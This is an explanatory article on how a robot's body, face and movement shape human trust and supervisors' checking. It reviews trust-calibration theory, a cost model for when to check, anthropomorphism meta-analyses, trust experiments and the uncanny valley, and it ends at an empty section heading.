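# How a robot's body and movement affect human trust and oversight

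## What does it mean to trust a robot too much or too little?

Trust in robots is a subject within human–robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots work together and share space. Much of its vocabulary comes from older research on automation with no real body, such as autopilots and factory control systems. People can see how tall a robot is, whether it has a face and how it walks, and they form an opinion of it before it has done any work. That opinion matters most among the people responsible for noticing when the robot goes wrong. A supervisor who expects too much of the robot may stop monitoring it, while one who expects too little may spend time monitoring it unnecessarily or switch it off.

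At a car-parts factory in South Carolina, the German manufacturer Schaeffler uses a humanoid robot called Digit to carry 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt about a minute's walk away. The worker who used to carry the baskets was promoted to a supervisory post, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*. Digit stands 5 feet 9 inches tall and has LED "eyes" that point toward whatever it is working on. The Digits in that account could not detect people nearby, so they worked behind a plexiglass barrier, but a supervisor who met those eyes could easily suppose that the robot had noticed someone standing there. Anyone who supervises such a robot must also decide, hundreds of times a day, whether to check that a basket has landed on the belt or assume that it has and attend to something else.

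### Where legged robots work in late 2026

Few humanoids do paid work yet, though the number is rising fast. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites an estimate from the market-research firm IDC that makers shipped close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026. About 70 percent went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres, and around 30 percent went into real-world work, up from about 16 percent in 2025. The industrial jobs are narrow. Digit moves plastic totes in a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, and Figure AI's robots loaded sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant for 11 months before the company retired them. Counterpoint Research separately put third-quarter shipments above 16,000. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.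 Most people near a robot in such places are bystanders.

Agility Robotics has its Digit robot at nine customer sites and has logged more than 65,000 operating hours, as Crowe notes in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026). GXO and another robot maker, Apptronik, will begin trials in 2027 and, if those succeed, intend to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

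The barriers between robots and people are also starting to come down. Agility designed its newest model, Digit 5, to work near people without one. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot stops or sits when it might otherwise hit someone, and it gives visual and sound alerts before it moves. The article also warns that legged humanoids remain less predictable near people than comparable wheeled machines. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, presented the collision-avoidance routine as an emotion, describing the robot as cowering and dropping to its knees when a person comes round the corner.

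Four-legged robots reached commercial use earlier. The best known, Boston Dynamics' Spot, mostly walks inspection rounds at industrial sites, and an operator can take over remotely.

Human oversight varies from robot to robot. A factory robot may have a supervisor on the same floor. Wheeled sidewalk delivery robots have remote staff, and one worker may watch twenty or more machines and wait for one to stall, as Rojas (2026) describes in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*. Some humanoids have a person steering them the whole time. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) profiles a man who can spend eight hours a day training a robot by steering it to pour the same cup of coffee. Someone who sees only the robot may be unable to tell which kind of oversight it has. Manufacturers' demo videos are little help, since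 they may show the one success in a hundred attempts, as Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Robotics researchers often borrow their definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Other researchers had defined it as a willingness to become vulnerable, or as the act of relying itself. Lee and See kept these apart using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour, which covers whether a person follows the robot,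 delegates to it, checks it, avoids it or overrides it.

Separating trust from behavior is useful because many other factors also affect what people do. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also matter.

People can also rely on a robot they have stopped trusting. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and made odd requests, some of which meant damaging property or leaking information. The erratic behaviour lowered participants' ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but had no effect on their willingness to do what it asked. An experimenter who collected only the ratings would have wrongly concluded that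 participants had become more careful.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the robot. It is how much the robot deserves to be relied on for a given task and setting. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Over-trust means trusting a robot more than its performance warrants, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, means trusting it less. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

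Calibration alone is too coarse a measure of trust. Suppose one robot succeeds at 60 percent of its attempts and another at 90 percent, and a supervisor believes that both succeed at 75 percent. The supervisor's trust is right on average, even though it is wrong about each robot. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust.

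Their other measure is specificity. Functional specificity means trust is limited to a particular task or mode, so a supervisor who has seen Digit carry a thousand baskets does not assume it can also load a press. Temporal specificity means trust changes with the robot's capability from moment to moment, such as when the floor gets wet or a sensor gets dirty.

A robot's body seems most likely to cause trouble by making trust less specific. The face and legs are the same on every task and at every hour of the shift, so trust based on them gives people no reason to distinguish between tasks or times. That trust will tend to spread from tasks the robot does well to tasks it does badly. Movement is a partial exception, since a stumble can coincide with a real fault.

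### When a supervisor should check

Trust bears on oversight through the decision described at the start, whether to inspect what the robot has just done. A simple rule covers it. The supervisor checks when

(1 − believed reliability) × cost of a missed failure > cost of checking.

Suppose a missed failure causes a loss of 100 units, a check uses 3 units, and a check catches every failure in time to prevent the loss. If the supervisor believes the robot's reliability is 0.97, the expected loss from not checking is 0.03 × 100 = 3 units, the same as the check uses. The supervisor therefore checks only when believed reliability is below 0.97.

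The belief drives the decision, but the robot's true reliability determines what the decision costs:

| True reliability | Believed reliability | Supervisor's choice | Expected cost per action | Cost of the better choice | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.98 | Does not check | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | Checks | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.95, rising to 0.96 | Checks in both cases | 3 | 3 | 0 |

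The first row shows over-trust. The supervisor expects to lose 2 by not checking but actually loses 5, when checking would have lost only 3. The second row shows under-trust, where the supervisor gives up 3 to avoid an expected loss of 1. The avoidable loss is 2 in both rows only because of the numbers chosen. A robot that made one carry a minute for eight hours would make 480 carries. At a true reliability of 0.95, about 24 of them would fail, and in the first row nobody would catch any. The needless checks in the second row are a small, steady loss that anyone can see.

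The third row matters most for interpreting the research because it shows that trust ratings can change while oversight does not. The supervisor's trust has risen, and a sensitive enough questionnaire would detect the increase, but the supervisor still checks every action. However, an equally small change in belief, from 0.965 to 0.975, ends checking altogether.

Real robots can sit close to such a threshold. Sellers notes that Agility reported roughly 98 percent operational accuracy for Digit over about 25,000 totes at Schaeffler. If that figure means the share of totes moved without a mishap, about 500 totes had one. It is also hard to tell by watching a robot whether its reliability is above or below 0.97. A robot with a reliability of 0.98 completes twenty carries without a failure about 67 percent of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.95 does so about 36 percent of the time. A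 supervisor who has seen twenty clean carries therefore still knows rather little about the robot's reliability, and may judge it by the robot's looks instead.

A robot's form could also affect the other terms in the rule. Aroyo and colleagues cite a definition by Wagner and colleagues, in which over-trust means underestimating the chance of a failure, the loss it would cause, or both. If a soft, rounded body led a supervisor to put the cost of a failure at 50 when it was really 100, the threshold would fall to 0.94. A robot with a reliability of 0.95 would then go unchecked, even though the supervisor had judged its reliability correctly. The cost of checking also varies. A remote worker watching twenty robots on screen has to look away from nineteen to check one. If that raises the cost of a check from 3 to 5, the threshold justifiably drops to 0.95, so rare checking alone does not prove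 over-trust.

The rule is an idealisation. Human checks miss some failures, and a check that caught only 60 percent of them would be worth making only if the supervisor believed the robot's reliability was below 0.95. Supervisors also don't do this arithmetic, and Lee and See note that reliance is often a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. The rule still provides a standard for judging whether someone checked too little or too much, and by how much.

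### How to isolate an effect of form

People who build robots tend to assume that a robot's body affects how much people trust it. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises an industry panel's view that physicality and body language build trust in robots, and that surprising behaviour can quickly destroy it. This view is based on experience and may well be right, but it isn't backed by an experiment that separates the effect of a robot's body from that of its performance.

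Outside the laboratory, it is hard to separate the effect of a robot's form on trust from the effect of its actual reliability. Legged humanoids are currently less predictable than wheeled robots, so a supervisor who watches a humanoid more closely may be responding sensibly to its actual risk. To show an effect of form alone, an experiment has to hold the robot's behaviour constant, vary its form or movement, and compare people's reliance on the robot with its known reliability.

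Such an experiment might give two groups of supervisors the same robot with the same program, but with a face on its head for one group and a plain sensor housing for the other. Both versions drop the same 5 percent of baskets at the same points in the shift, and the experimenter counts how often people check. If supervisors check the robot with the face less often, the face caused the difference. Whether that is bad depends on the robot's known reliability. At 0.95, with the costs used above, the supervisors ought to be checking, so the face has caused over-reliance. At 0.99, the same drop in checking would be an improvement.

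Movement is harder to test in this way because it is part of what a robot does. "Behaviour" here has to mean which actions succeed, which fail, and how long each takes. A slower gait gives people more time to step in, so a difference in interventions could come from the extra time rather than from any impression the gait made.

Experiments on trust often vary something other than the robot's body. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between a day safari, with no way to call, and a dull drive to a village from which they could check on the feeding and raise an alarm if it had failed. The robot worked well for most of the trip and then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth week, and the cat died if the participant was out on safari for all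 three. Trust rose quickly with good experience, and checking calls fell. The study has two of the parts needed to test whether a robot's body affects checking: a record of failures that the experimenters controlled, and a choice that closely resembles the checking rule, since each check meant giving up a day's safari. But the experimenters varied only what participants learned about the robot's skill and reputation, so the result shows how a good record reduces checking, not whether the robot's body affects it.

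Studies that vary only a robot's reliability have the same gap. They can show whether people notice that one robot fails more often than another, which is a question about resolution, but not whether a face or a gait would have changed how much people relied on either robot.

Studies that collect only ratings have a different problem. They typically show people pictures or short films of several robots and ask how trustworthy each one seems. Researchers vary the robots' form, often with excellent control, but the robots don't perform a task, so there is no reliability to compare the ratings with. Without that comparison, a rating of 5 out of 7 can't be judged too high or too low. These studies can show at most that form changes first impressions, and they leave open whether those impressions affect oversight.

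### Questionnaires, behavioural measures and effect size

Questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about a robot, for example that it is dependable, and average the answers into a score. They are cheap, and they measure the attitude itself, which no one can observe directly. But people have nothing at stake when they tick a box, which makes questionnaires weaker evidence about oversight. Lee and See report a mismatch between scores and behavior in a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored as more complacent detected more of its failures, 53.4 percent compared with only 18.7 percent for the others.

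Behavioural measures record what people do: how often they check, how long they wait before pressing stop, whether they take the robot's advice over their own judgement, and how close they stand. These measures are closer to oversight, but the same action can have several causes. Ullrich and colleagues treat the decision to use a robot as a stand-in for trust, but acknowledge that people may also use one out of habit. Someone who doesn't press stop may trust the robot, be busy, or not want to spoil the experiment. In a well-known staged fire evacuation, people followed a robot they had seen fail, and their reasons are similarly unclear. The best studies collect both kinds of measure, so that readers can see where the results differ.

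Researchers often report a difference as an effect size, *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. If people rate a robot with a face 5.0 on average and the same robot without one 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though these labels can make a difference sound bigger than it is. With a *d* of 0.5 and bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen person who saw the face gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did not about 64 percent of the time. If the face made no difference, that figure would be 50 percent.

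The same *d* for a trust rating can correspond to different changes in oversight, depending on how close supervisors already are to the threshold at which they stop checking. Suppose supervisors' beliefs about a robot's reliability follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and a friendlier face raises everyone's belief by half a standard deviation. The share of supervisors above the 0.97 threshold, who therefore stop checking, rises from about 2 percent to about 7 percent. If the mean had started at 0.97, the same shift would have raised that share from 50 percent to 69 percent.

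## Does a more human-like body make people trust a robot more?

People often report on questionnaires that they trust a robot moderately more when its body is more human-like, though there are many exceptions. The evidence that a human-like body changes how people use a robot is much weaker. An effect on trust is plausible because people guess what a machine can do from its shape, and for most machines they guess well.

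### Guessing abilities from shape

Haring, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *FFAB*, called the tendency to infer a robot's abilities from its appearance the form-function attribution bias. People expect a robot with legs to manage stairs and one with eyes to see. Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, advises professional robot builders that a robot's appearance leads customers to expect a certain level of ability and intelligence, and that they will reject a robot that falls short.

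His examples come from iRobot, the company he co-founded. The Roomba vacuum cleaner's flat disk shape suggests that it can't climb a step, and its handle suggests that a person can pick it up. Both are true. The Packbot, a remote-controlled military robot, runs on tracks like a small tank, which suggests that it can cross stairs and rubble. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Packbots drove up rubble-covered staircases inside the wrecked reactor buildings and pointed their cameras at pressure gauges in highly radioactive areas.

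In both examples, people can see the part that performs the task. The Packbot's tracks carry it over rubble, so they are good evidence that it can cross rubble. A face is much weaker evidence of what a robot can do, since a designer can fit eyes to a robot that can't detect the person in front of it, as with the Digits at Schaeffler. Hands are somewhere in between. A robot needs some sort of gripper to open a door, but five fingers show only that it might be able to, because it also needs the right software, which people can't see.

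Brooks worries mainly about sales, because disappointed customers don't come back. For oversight, the period before the disappointment is more dangerous, because the supervisor still believes the robot is as capable as it looks.

### Treating a robot like a person

A human shape can also lead people to apply what they know about other people to a robot. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes designing human-like qualities into a robot ("anthropomimesis") from perceiving them ("anthropomorphism"). An experimenter controls only the design, and a human-like design doesn't always make people perceive the robot as human-like.

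Researchers disagree about why people anthropomorphize robots. *We Do Not Anthropomorphize a Robot Based Only on Its Cover* (2023), a review of 134 experiments, compares two explanations. One, the mere appearance hypothesis, is that anything that looks like a person triggers the mental habits people use with each other. Some experiments on perspective-taking fit this. Participants more often imagined a scene from the viewpoint of NAO, a small humanoid, or Baxter, a two-armed factory robot with a screen for a face, than from that of an abstract-looking robot or a cat. They did so even more often with a very lifelike android. But when Baxter's face looked off to one side, participants took its viewpoint no more often than when it had no head, so the face seems to have mattered mostly because it was looking at something.

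The review favours the SEEK theory (for sociality, effectance and elicited agent knowledge), which gives more weight to the person and the situation. People know far more about people than about robots, so by default they think of a robot as they would a person until they have a better model. They do this more when the robot's behaviour is hard to predict or when they are lonely, and less when they have dealt with robots before. On this evidence, a human-like appearance is neither necessary nor sufficient for anthropomorphism. People anthropomorphize cars and geometric figures, and in one experiment children aged 4 to 11 attributed mental states in much the same way to the humanoid robot NAO and to a voice assistant with no human shape.

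Appearance still makes some difference. In *Beyond human-likeness*, Jastrzab Binney, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024) scanned the brains of 42 people while they played games against a person, a humanoid robot, a more mechanical robot and a computer algorithm. People attributed more of a mind to the more human-like opponents. How social the opponent seemed mattered at least as much, but that finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs a separate test.

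Habits learned with people mislead supervisors about robots because human abilities usually go together. A person who can carry a basket across a factory can also notice a puddle, step round a colleague and say when something is wrong. A robot may be able to carry the basket but do none of the rest, and a supervisor who assumes it has all these abilities will trust it too much.

The same habits can make people expect too little of a robot. People can't see behind themselves, so someone standing behind a humanoid may assume it hasn't detected them, even if it has cameras facing in every direction. A robot that drops three baskets in a row may have trouble with only one kind of basket. A supervisor who judges it like a human colleague, who would probably be tired and likely to slip up elsewhere, will take it off jobs it does well.

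People also take a humanoid's gaze, posture and motion as signals of intent, as Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) note in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*. They often explain a robot's mistakes as deliberate choices, according to Esposito, Rossi and Rossi in *Exploring the Influence of Human‑Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors*. A supervisor who thinks a robot misplaced a basket on purpose may wait to find out why and miss the chance to stop it. Esposito and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether a human-like appearance makes people more likely to see a robot's mistakes as deliberate.

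### Pooled results from many experiments

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 187 effects from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants in total, an average of fewer than 80 per study. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Here, a positive effect size (*d*) means that the more human-like design scored higher.

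| Outcome | Effect size *d* | Chance that a random person who met the more human-like robot scores higher than one who met the other |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.50 | 64% |
| Trust | 0.73 | 70% |
| Behaviour | 0.32 | 59% |
| Task performance | 0.26 (interval includes zero) | 57% |
| Perceived safety | 0.17 (interval includes zero) | 55% |

Human-like design may have no average effect on task performance or perceived safety, because the confidence interval for each (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) includes zero.

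An effect of 0.73 on trust is big enough to matter. In the earlier example, if supervisors' beliefs about reliability rose by 0.73 standard deviations, the share who stop checking would rise from about 2 percent to about 10 percent. But a trust score is not the same as a belief about reliability, and the smaller effect on behaviour (0.32) suggests that people act on only part of the change in their attitudes. The gap between the two effects may slightly overstate this, because behaviour in an experiment depends on many things besides the robot, and the extra variation makes *d* smaller even when the underlying effect is the same.

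The 0.73 also shouldn't be attributed to robots' bodies, because Roesler and colleagues counted several kinds of human-like design, including how a robot communicates. In the studies that changed only appearance, or only movement, the only reliable effect was on how people perceived the robot. Perhaps a face makes a robot seem more human without making it seem more dependable. Or there may have been too few studies to tell, since dividing the 187 effects by type of design and type of outcome leaves few in each group.

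Roesler and colleagues also excluded studies of the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that people recoil from things that look almost human. Their average therefore leaves out some of the designs most likely to backfire, and we can learn little from it about how people would respond to a robot made as lifelike as possible.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) found 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010, with 10 papers usable for correlations and 11 for experimental comparisons. A robot's performance, which includes its reliability and false alarms, correlated with trust at *r* = 0.34, so it accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). The robot's other attributes had a relatively small association with trust. That category combines anthropomorphism with the robot's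 personality and how close it is, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a human-like body.

Hancock and colleagues also report an overall experimental effect of *d* = 0.71. This doesn't confirm Roesler and colleagues' similar figure of 0.73 for trust, because the 0.71 pools everything the experimenters varied, including how well the robot worked.

Hancock and colleagues retell two stories from the US military that fit the idea that a robot's performance is important to trust. Both involve tracked robots that looked nothing like a person. A bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work. An armed robot called SWORD was sent to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they didn't trust it to be safe.

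*Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), an update, kept the same broad categories of human, robot and context, and added specific factors that newer studies had linked to trust.

An older meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues covers 25 studies, from 1996 to 2005, of faces on automated systems in general. According to the summary in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023), adding a human-like face explained about 2 percent of the variation in people's ratings and about 2 percent in behavioural measures such as task performance. Each is equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.3, so here the effects on ratings and behaviour were about the same size. Making the face more realistic improved ratings by a smaller amount and had no effect on behaviour. Yee and colleagues suspected that some of these small effects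 arose because participants responded as they thought the experimenters wanted.

### Surveys, pictures and videos

People differ a good deal more than averages like these show. Pinney, Carroll and Newbury (2022), in *Human-robot interaction*, showed 74 people pictures of the Canbot U03, a robot with one screen for a face and another on its chest. Half of them, 37 people, said they would trust the unmodified robot, 28 percent were unsure and 22 percent said no. When shown the robot with a face added, 20 of the 37 said they would no longer trust it or were unsure, while 52 percent of those who had been unsure now said they would trust it.

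The percentages imply that the face led 20 people to stop trusting the robot and about 11 of the unsure to start. The face therefore reduced the number who trusted the robot, unless at least nine of the roughly 16 people who had said no also changed their minds. The average alone would have shown a small drop and hidden that a large share of the participants had changed their answer. Their comments were just as divided. One wanted robots to look less human because human features made them seem "more deceptive", and 80 percent disliked a version with realistic human eyes.

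Pinney and colleagues also ran something closer to a test of reliance. They showed people six versions of the robot, each with a different answer to 997 × 1,066 on its chest, and asked which one was right. Sixty-four percent chose a version with few visual modifications, whose answer was wrong. About 17 percent would have chosen it by chance. The researchers conclude that appearance determined people's choices. It may have, but the answers differed too, and some people may have picked the number that seemed most plausible. Participants also had nothing to lose by being wrong.

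A much bigger survey concerned ergoCub, a humanoid designed to lift loads together with a person. Sartore, Elobaid and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots through Optimization*, asked 500 people who work in manufacturing and 350 who work in healthcare to rate the appeal of four robots out of 10:

| Robot | Manufacturing | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| NAO | 7.0 | 6.5 |
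| ergoCub | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| R1 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Baxter | about 5 | 4.3 |

Sartore and colleagues take Baxter's last place as a sign that humanoid form and mobility matter for acceptance. But the four robots differ in many ways besides how human they look, and Baxter itself has two arms and a face. The survey also measured liking and emotions, not trust. Sartore and colleagues describe NAO, the robot respondents liked best, as unsuited to physical work with people, so workers could like it and still reasonably not trust it to help carry a heavy load. Liking didn't rule out unease either, as 21 percent of the manufacturing group rated the anxiety ergoCub evoked at 4 or 5 out of 5.

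The effect of a human-like body also depends on the robot's job. In *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions*, Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle (2020) gave 228 people in an online survey a description and a picture of a robot that worked either in production or in care. Each person saw both a human-like and a functional-looking version. Of the four combinations, people trusted the functional-looking production robot most. On a scale from 0 for "usable" to 5 for "inoperable", they gave that robot 1.00 and its human-like counterpart 1.64. In care the order reversed, with 0.97 for the human-like robot and 1.64 for the functional one. People also thought the human-like care robot was much more warm-hearted and a good deal weaker. Even before people see a robot do anything, a human-like body seems to raise their expectations for jobs like looking after someone and lower them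 for jobs like running a machine. A factory supervisor may therefore be less likely than a nurse to trust a humanoid too much on sight.

Seeing how well a robot performs has a clear effect on how much people trust it. Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, showed 155 people a video of Pepper, a service robot, guessing which of three shells hid an object. It guessed right either three times out of four or once out of four. For some viewers the robot had a name, spoke with a human voice and pointed at its choice, and for others it had no name and displayed its answers on a tablet. Viewers trusted the robot more when it guessed better, and the human-like features did not change the size of this effect. A companion experiment with 157 people found the same pattern for warmth, which the researchers varied by changing whether the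 robot's intentions matched the human player's. On one of the trust measures, viewers who saw the robot as more human-like responded differently to its competence and warmth, but this reflects differences among viewers and can't show what the design caused. Both groups saw the same Pepper body, so the experiments are better evidence about voice and gesture than about body shape.

Wittmann (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, had 65 people work with a robot rather than watch one. They played a game set in a virtual factory, doing final assembly alongside a collaborative robot, or cobot. Some had a mechanical-looking version and the others a human-like one. Trust rose during the game in both groups, as did ratings of the robot's reliability and helpfulness. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, although Wittmann had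 expected the human-like robot to score higher.

This result from the cobot game fits poorly with an effect on trust as large as 0.73, but it is quite compatible with a moderate effect. With about 32 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.73 roughly four times in five, but it would miss a true effect of 0.5 about half the time.

### Does a human-like face change how well people use advice?

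Carter and colleagues directly measured whether people relied on a robot at the right moments, which none of these ratings show. They based their experiment on what they call the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), in which trust is a person's confidence in predicting when the automation will fail. That confidence grows each time the automation performs as expected and falls with each surprise. The model therefore implies that human-like features should improve calibration only if they help people predict failures. A pleasant face may raise expectations at first, but it doesn't help with this, so the effect should soon fade with experience.

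Ninety-eight undergraduates used a simulated submarine periscope to identify ships in 96 pictures. Each picture showed a warship or a merchant ship on one of eight headings. An automated adviser called SAM suggested an answer, which the participant accepted or replaced. SAM was right for exactly half the pictures. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. The participants knew that it was less reliable in haze and fog, but not by how much, and they found out after each ship whether their own answer was correct.

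Half the participants saw SAM on screen as a humanoid robot, and the other half saw a camera lens inspired by HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. To choose the robot's face, Carter and colleagues showed ten faces to 50 online workers, two at a time, and used the one that the workers most often picked as more competent and trustworthy. SAM also had one of three voices. The first was a monotone, and the second rose and fell in pitch at random. The third rose in pitch on whichever part of the answer was wrong, as if SAM were unsure of it, and fell on the parts that were right.

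To measure how well people used the advice, the researchers compared how often each person accepted correct advice with how often they accepted incorrect advice. They converted both proportions to standard-deviation units and subtracted the second from the first. The result, *d′* ("d-prime"), is unrelated to the effect size *d*. Someone who accepts correct and incorrect advice equally often has a *d′* of 0, while someone who accepts 84 percent of the correct advice and 16 percent of the incorrect advice has a *d′* of about 2.

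| Version of SAM | Mean *d′* | Roughly equivalent to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | 2.87 | 92% of good advice, 8% of bad |
| Humanoid face | 3.06 | 94% of good, 6% of bad |
| Monotone voice | 2.06 | 85% of good, 15% of bad |
| Random inflection | 2.16 | 86% of good, 14% of bad |
| Meaningful inflection | 4.54 | 99% of good, 1% of bad |

(The last column assumes that a person makes both kinds of mistake equally often.)

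The face made no detectable difference to *d′*, and the average trust rating was 4.93 for both the lens and the face. The meaningful voice made a very large difference to *d′*. People who heard it were also more confident in the advice they accepted, and they were the only group whose use of SAM clearly improved over the session. People rated the random voice as more human-like than the monotone and about as human-like as the meaningful voice, but it did not improve their accuracy.

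The meaningful voice's success is unsurprising because it was in effect an alarm that sounded every time SAM was wrong, and the researchers had trained people to recognise it. A plain beep might have worked just as well, and HATEM predicts that any medium would work if it carried the information. The finding about the face matters more for oversight, but it calls for caution for several reasons.

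*d′* measures how well people tell good advice from bad, and it is designed to exclude any general readiness to accept advice. Suppose the face had made people more accepting of both kinds, so that someone who used to accept 84 percent of the good advice and 16 percent of the bad now accepted 93 and 31 percent. Their *d′* would still be about 2, but out of 48 wrong answers they would now accept about 15 instead of 8. In the terms used earlier, *d′* is close to a measure of resolution, and a face could cause over-reliance without changing it. The identical trust ratings make such a shift less likely but don't rule it out.

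The experiment was also small for this purpose, with 93 people after exclusions, or about 46 for each appearance. By a rough calculation, the effect of the face on *d′* was about 0.1 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, so an effect as large as Roesler and colleagues' 0.32 for behaviour would fit the data.

Participants may also not have seen the face as particularly human. According to the abstract, they rated the humanoid as more human-like than the lens, but in the results the two groups gave almost the same ratings, with the lens slightly ahead. Carter and colleagues then showed both images to 17 other people, who rated the humanoid far higher. They suggest that people notice the difference only when they have something to compare an image with. That is plausible, but a supervisor at work usually sees only one kind of robot. If a humanoid face on its own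 doesn't strike people as more human than a camera lens, it is unlikely to mislead them. However, SAM was only a picture on a screen, and a robot that stands as tall as a person and turns its head might be harder to overlook.

Other experiments had similar results. Carter and colleagues describe an investment game with six levels of facial realism, in which people preferred the more realistic faces but entrusted no more money to them. They also cite studies of a simulated bomb-disposal robot, a drone that searched for potholes and an industrial robot, none of which found that human-like features changed behaviour such as how people divided their attention or whether they relied on the machine. Christoforakos and colleagues cite work by Kulms and Kopp in which people gave a more human-like adviser higher trust ratings, but their behaviour seemed to depend on the quality of its advice. But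 in one study, younger people relied more on a medical app when it showed a photograph of a young doctor, though older people did not.

On balance, a robot's form affects people's opinions of it more reliably than it affects their use of it. The most likely reason is that people learn about a robot by using it. In the periscope task they learned after every ship whether their answer had been right, and SAM gave bad advice half the time, so within a few minutes they knew far more about it than they could have guessed from its face. Many supervisors learn much more slowly. If a robot succeeds 98 times in 100 and its supervisor checks one action in ten, the supervisor will find a failure only about once in every 500 actions, so a first impression can last much longer. Experiments with frequent failures and instant feedback are therefore the least likely to detect an effect of form on reliance,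 and most of the evidence that form has little effect on use may not apply to reliable robots that people rarely check.

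## Does looking almost human make people distrust a robot?

The uncanny valley is the hypothesis that people like robots more as they look more human, until the robots look almost human and become eerie. More human-like designs seem to raise trust moderately, but very lifelike robots would be an exception if eeriness lowers trust. Experimenters can make faces look eerie quite reliably, but they have tested few real robots that look almost human. The evidence that eeriness makes people rely less on a robot is even weaker.

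### Mori's hypothesis

Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed the uncanny valley in 1970 in a little-read Japanese journal. He called it *bukimi no tani*, and the English term comes from a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt (Kageki, 2012, *An Uncanny Mind*). In the authorised translation, *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), his graph plots an observer's affinity for a thing against how human it looks. The Japanese word for affinity, *shinwakan*, has no direct English equivalent. Translators have also used "familiarity", "warmth" and "likability", so later researchers have not all measured the same thing.

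An industrial robot arm is near the origin of the graph because it looks little like a person and people feel little affinity for it. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up the first hill. A realistic prosthetic hand is near the bottom of the valley. It passes for a real hand until someone shakes it and is startled by its cold, boneless grip. A bunraku puppet, from traditional Japanese theatre, is less realistic than the hand up close, but people feel more affinity for it because they watch from a distance and become absorbed in the play. A healthy person is on the second peak, and a corpse is at the bottom of the valley.

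Mori also argued that movement makes the peaks higher and the valley deeper, but later experiments have rarely supported this. One of his examples was a robot with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, shown at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka. Its designer reported that its smile looked creepy when slowed to half speed. Mori advised designers to build moderately human-like robots, at the first peak, rather than risk the valley by aiming for the second.

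Mori had no measurements and drew the curve from personal experience and conjecture. *No Place for Robots* criticises the almost "natural-law" status the idea has since acquired.

### Why almost-human things might be eerie

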